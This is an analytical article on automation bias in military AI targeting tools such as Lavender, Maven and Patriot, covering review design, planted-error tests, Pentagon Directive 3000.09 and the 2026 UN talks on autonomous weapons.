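Judging first is also hard to apply to software like Lavender, because analysts open a person's file because of the software's score. An analyst who knows this has in effect already seen the advice. One solution is to mix in files that the software scored low and hide all the scores. With one such decoy for every real candidate, the analyst has twice as many files to read. Hiding the scores for a random tenth of the files would take less work. It wouldn't protect the other nine tenths, but it would show how often analysts reach the software's conclusion without its help.

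### How much the system decides

In a 2004 paper, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued against highly automated decision aids in military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. She wrote that people tend not to look for contrary information once they have accepted a computer's solution. Her work on interfaces for planning missile strikes suggests that operators accept more wrong plans when more of the decision is automated.

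Planning software can list every missile that could reach a target, rank them, recommend one, or assign one unless the operator objects. Suppose it recommends a missile that will arrive after the target has moved. An operator with the full list can see that another missile would arrive five minutes earlier. If the screen shows only the recommendation, the operator has to suspect a problem before looking for an alternative. (Patriot's automatic mode went further still, by firing unless someone intervened.)

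The fuller display slows operators down when the machine is right. If comparing the options takes a minute and accepting a recommendation takes 20 seconds, reviewing 100 plans takes about 67 minutes longer. That delay is easy to justify for strikes on buildings but not for defence against missiles already in flight, so the best design depends on how soon the target will move or the enemy will strike.

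### Showing uncertainty and giving reasons

A system can also display its confidence in each result, which helps people decide where to spend their time. In a hypothetical list of 100 targets, the system is 95% confident in each of 80 and 60% confident in each of the other 20. If those figures are accurate, we would expect four errors among the 80 and eight among the 20. A reviewer who checks only the 20 doubtful targets examines a fifth of the list and could catch two thirds of the expected errors.

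The best evidence for showing operators how confident an automated aid is comes from aviation. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter reported a simulator study of 30 pilots who had an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information about the aid's confidence had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

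But a confidence figure is useful only if it reflects the likely causes of error. Software that relies on an old database record labelled "military compound" might report 95% confidence without allowing for the chance that the compound has since become a school. That figure would make reviewers less likely to catch the mistake. For targets like the one in Minab, the age of the record would have been more useful than a percentage.

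Explanations carry a similar risk. In a 2025 review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti found that explanations meant to reduce automation bias may instead reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. This can happen when an explanation is too technical or demanding, since a reader who can't follow it may take its complexity as a sign of competence. It can also happen when an explanation is too simple, since it may leave out the doubtful step. It is unclear from the Israeli experiments whether military users have this problem.

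Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve "chain-of-thought" traces, the steps a language model writes out towards its answer. They say these traces should also be faithful, meaning they reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Such traces could help investigators after a bad strike. But a fluent trace on a reviewer's screen might make a wrong target more convincing, so there is a stronger case for keeping the traces than for showing them to everyone.

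### A second reviewer

Requiring a second person to verify each target adds less protection when both reviewers read the same file, because they are likely to miss the same things. If each reviewer misses 30% of the wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. But if the second reviewer catches only a tenth of what the first one missed, 27% of the wrong targets still get through, even though the review takes almost twice as much staff time.

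A 2000 study by Skitka and her colleagues suggests that adding a second person does not reduce automation bias. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to announce, and as likely to follow automated directions that other information contradicted. The Vincennes had a much larger crew, and a false report still reached the captain unchecked.

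Verification should help more if the second reviewer uses a different source. For a fixed target, the reviewer could examine a recent satellite image without knowing how the database describes the site. That takes more work than adding a signature, and sometimes there is no second source. The commander then has to decide with less certainty whether to attack, but this is still better than counting two readings of one database as two confirmations.

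### Fewer cases and the "AI-first" strategy

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer guarantees time to check each one. A limit of 20 targets in an eight-hour shift, for example, leaves 24 minutes for each. The limit can't ensure that reviewers use the time well, but without it they may be unable to follow a rule that requires careful review.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force, with a heavy emphasis on speed. This needn't mean shorter reviews. If software prepares a target file in minutes instead of hours, a command can use the time saved to check the file or produce more files. The danger is that the command will measure success by the number of targets, as the officers who worked with Lavender said their superiors did.

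A Maven team of 20 people with 1,000 targets to review in an eight-hour shift has 9.6 minutes of one person's time for each target. If three people review each target in turn, each has 3.2 minutes.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that human operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. If this took 15 minutes at each of three stages, 1,000 targets would need 750 hours, or about 94 people working one shift. That is nearly five times the size of the Maven team, but far fewer than the 2,000 people who reportedly did comparable work in 2003. The Pentagon could therefore add much more review and still save most of the labour, but it would lose some speed or some targets from the first day's list.

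More time may not be enough when errors are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for particular objects missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reviewers who rarely see a wrong target may have the same difficulty, even with few cases to review.

### Logging overrides and planting errors

Software can record each time a reviewer accepts or overrides its advice, how long the decision took and which files the reviewer opened. A commander could notice from these records that someone had approved 300 targets in a row, spending 20 seconds on each. The records cost little to keep, but as in Gaza, a low override rate could mean either that the reviewers were careless or that the list was accurate.

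A command can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting targets it knows to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. The estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If a whole team catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. Planting errors also makes wrong targets more common, which should help reviewers stay alert. A planted target could reach a launch crew, so the software must remove it automatically before anyone can order a strike.

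Logs could also make automation bias worse if superiors use them mainly to assign blame. An officer who wrongly overrides the software has a personal decision on record, while one who wrongly follows it can point to the recommendation. Officers should have to record a reason for accepting a target as well as for rejecting one, so that the log does not encourage deference.

### Who has taken part in the tests

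| Measure | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | More checking, but still incomplete | Civilians in a laboratory |
| Teaching about automation bias | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors | Civilians in a laboratory |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Less over-reliance | Members of the public |
| Showing the system's confidence | Fewer stalls in a simulator | Pilots |
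| Explanations | Less aversion; effect on accuracy unclear | Israeli military personnel |
| Working in pairs | No fewer errors | Civilians in a laboratory |

Only the Israeli experiments in this table used military personnel. These experiments measured willingness to strike, not whether participants caught known errors. The US Army's 2006 Patriot test also involved soldiers, but it tested new software and a new command post together, so their effects can't be separated. Kahn and colleagues write that states are still working out which techniques best reduce automation bias.

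The civilian studies are still useful, because there is no obvious reason why soldiers would need less time to read a file or notice a missing alert more easily. The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to soldiers at war. An army could test the measures cheaply by randomly assigning them to analysts in exercises that include some wrong targets.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a person need not approve every shot. A crew facing a salvo of missiles might reasonably let the system fire by itself, while an officer planning to bomb a building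 has less justification for doing so.

The directive also calls for realistic testing, adequate training, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements address some causes of automation bias, but an operator who understands the screen perfectly may still have only 20 seconds to read it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive has a more basic gap, because it covers weapons but not decision-support systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. In their view, policymakers have neglected this software because they wrongly assume that human judgment is safe as long as a person makes the final decision. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, name one accountable person for each engagement that involves them, and review their legality as it does for weapons. Their memo discusses the use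 of such systems in Iran, so the gap remained after the war began.

Opponents of a special rule reply that the law already covers these decisions. A commander must do everything feasible to verify a target, whether the recommendation came from Maven, a junior officer or a paper file, and remains responsible for the attack. A special rule might suggest that responsibility has partly moved to the software. It is also hard to decide what to regulate, since much ordinary software supports military decisions in some way.

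*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, partly supports the reply. It regards three international approaches as justifiable: including decision-support systems in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for them, or taking no special approach. It also explains that the risks differ because an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, whereas a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on its mistake. Over-reliance is therefore a more central problem for decision-support systems, because it can turn the person who should stop the mistake into a "passive approver".

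The reply is right that there is no legal vacuum, but the practical complaint remains. The duty to verify depends on what is feasible, and that depends partly on the staff, software and time that the military has provided. A commander may have done everything feasible in the three minutes available. The law of targeting also doesn't specify how many targets to give each reviewer, or whether a screen must show the age of a record, but a policy can settle such questions before a war.

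Simply adding decision-support systems to the directive wouldn't settle them either, because a command could claim that three minutes allowed an "appropriate" level of judgment. The specific duties in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' proposal are more useful. The Pentagon could keep these duties manageable by applying them only to software that nominates, identifies or ranks targets.

### The Political Declaration

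The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy covers decision-support systems, since its training provision applies to "military AI capabilities" in general. States should train people well enough to understand what these systems can and can't do, to judge their use in context, and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision applies both to people who operate a system and to those who approve its use, such as senior officers who never use the software themselves. According to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

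It is non-binding, and its other weakness is that it relies on training. A state could comply by giving officers a lecture on automation bias, without measuring whether they caught more errors afterwards. The qualification standards recommended in the CSET report would be an improvement if officers had to show that they could reject wrong advice, not just describe the bias in a written test.

### The UN text

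The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's December 2025 draft, says that states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also calls for realistic simulations, training, understandable interfaces and limits on how many attacks a weapon can carry out alone.

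In an earlier version from May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, states were asked to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. The change matters because detecting the bias requires a state to look for it, perhaps with planted errors, while a state can claim to mitigate it without ever measuring it.

The clause also doesn't cover many of the people most likely to need it. The December draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Lavender and Maven recommend targets but don't attack them, so the draft doesn't apply to an officer who approves their recommendations.

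Patriot may fall under the definition even when a soldier approves each shot. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the group adopted its final report in September 2026 that the definition depended on what a system is capable of doing. Patriot is capable of firing automatically, whichever mode its crew selects. On this reading, the clause could apply to the soldiers in the van but not to the analysts in a targeting centre.

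The final report weakened some other safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes, and that the final version has no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The article doesn't list the automation-bias clause among the deletions, but this doesn't prove that the clause survived. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on how to exercise human judgment.

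Another late change concerned what people must understand about a weapon. The chair said understanding was difficult to ensure, so the revised draft would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). States can achieve this more easily, but it protects less against automation bias. Tesla owners, for example, could have learned Autopilot's limits from the manual, but few seem to have read it.

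Governments also disagree about how much the text requires. Turkey said that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control. Russia said that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The review conference of November 2026

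The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, while at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

The talks ended in a compromise early on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately,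 noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

States could use the two years to specify which measures against automation bias they expect from one another. They could, for instance, require regular tests of how many known errors operators catch. An army can run such tests without revealing its software. But as long as the definition covers only weapons that can attack by themselves, even a binding treaty would leave tools like Maven and Lavender to national policy and the existing law of war.
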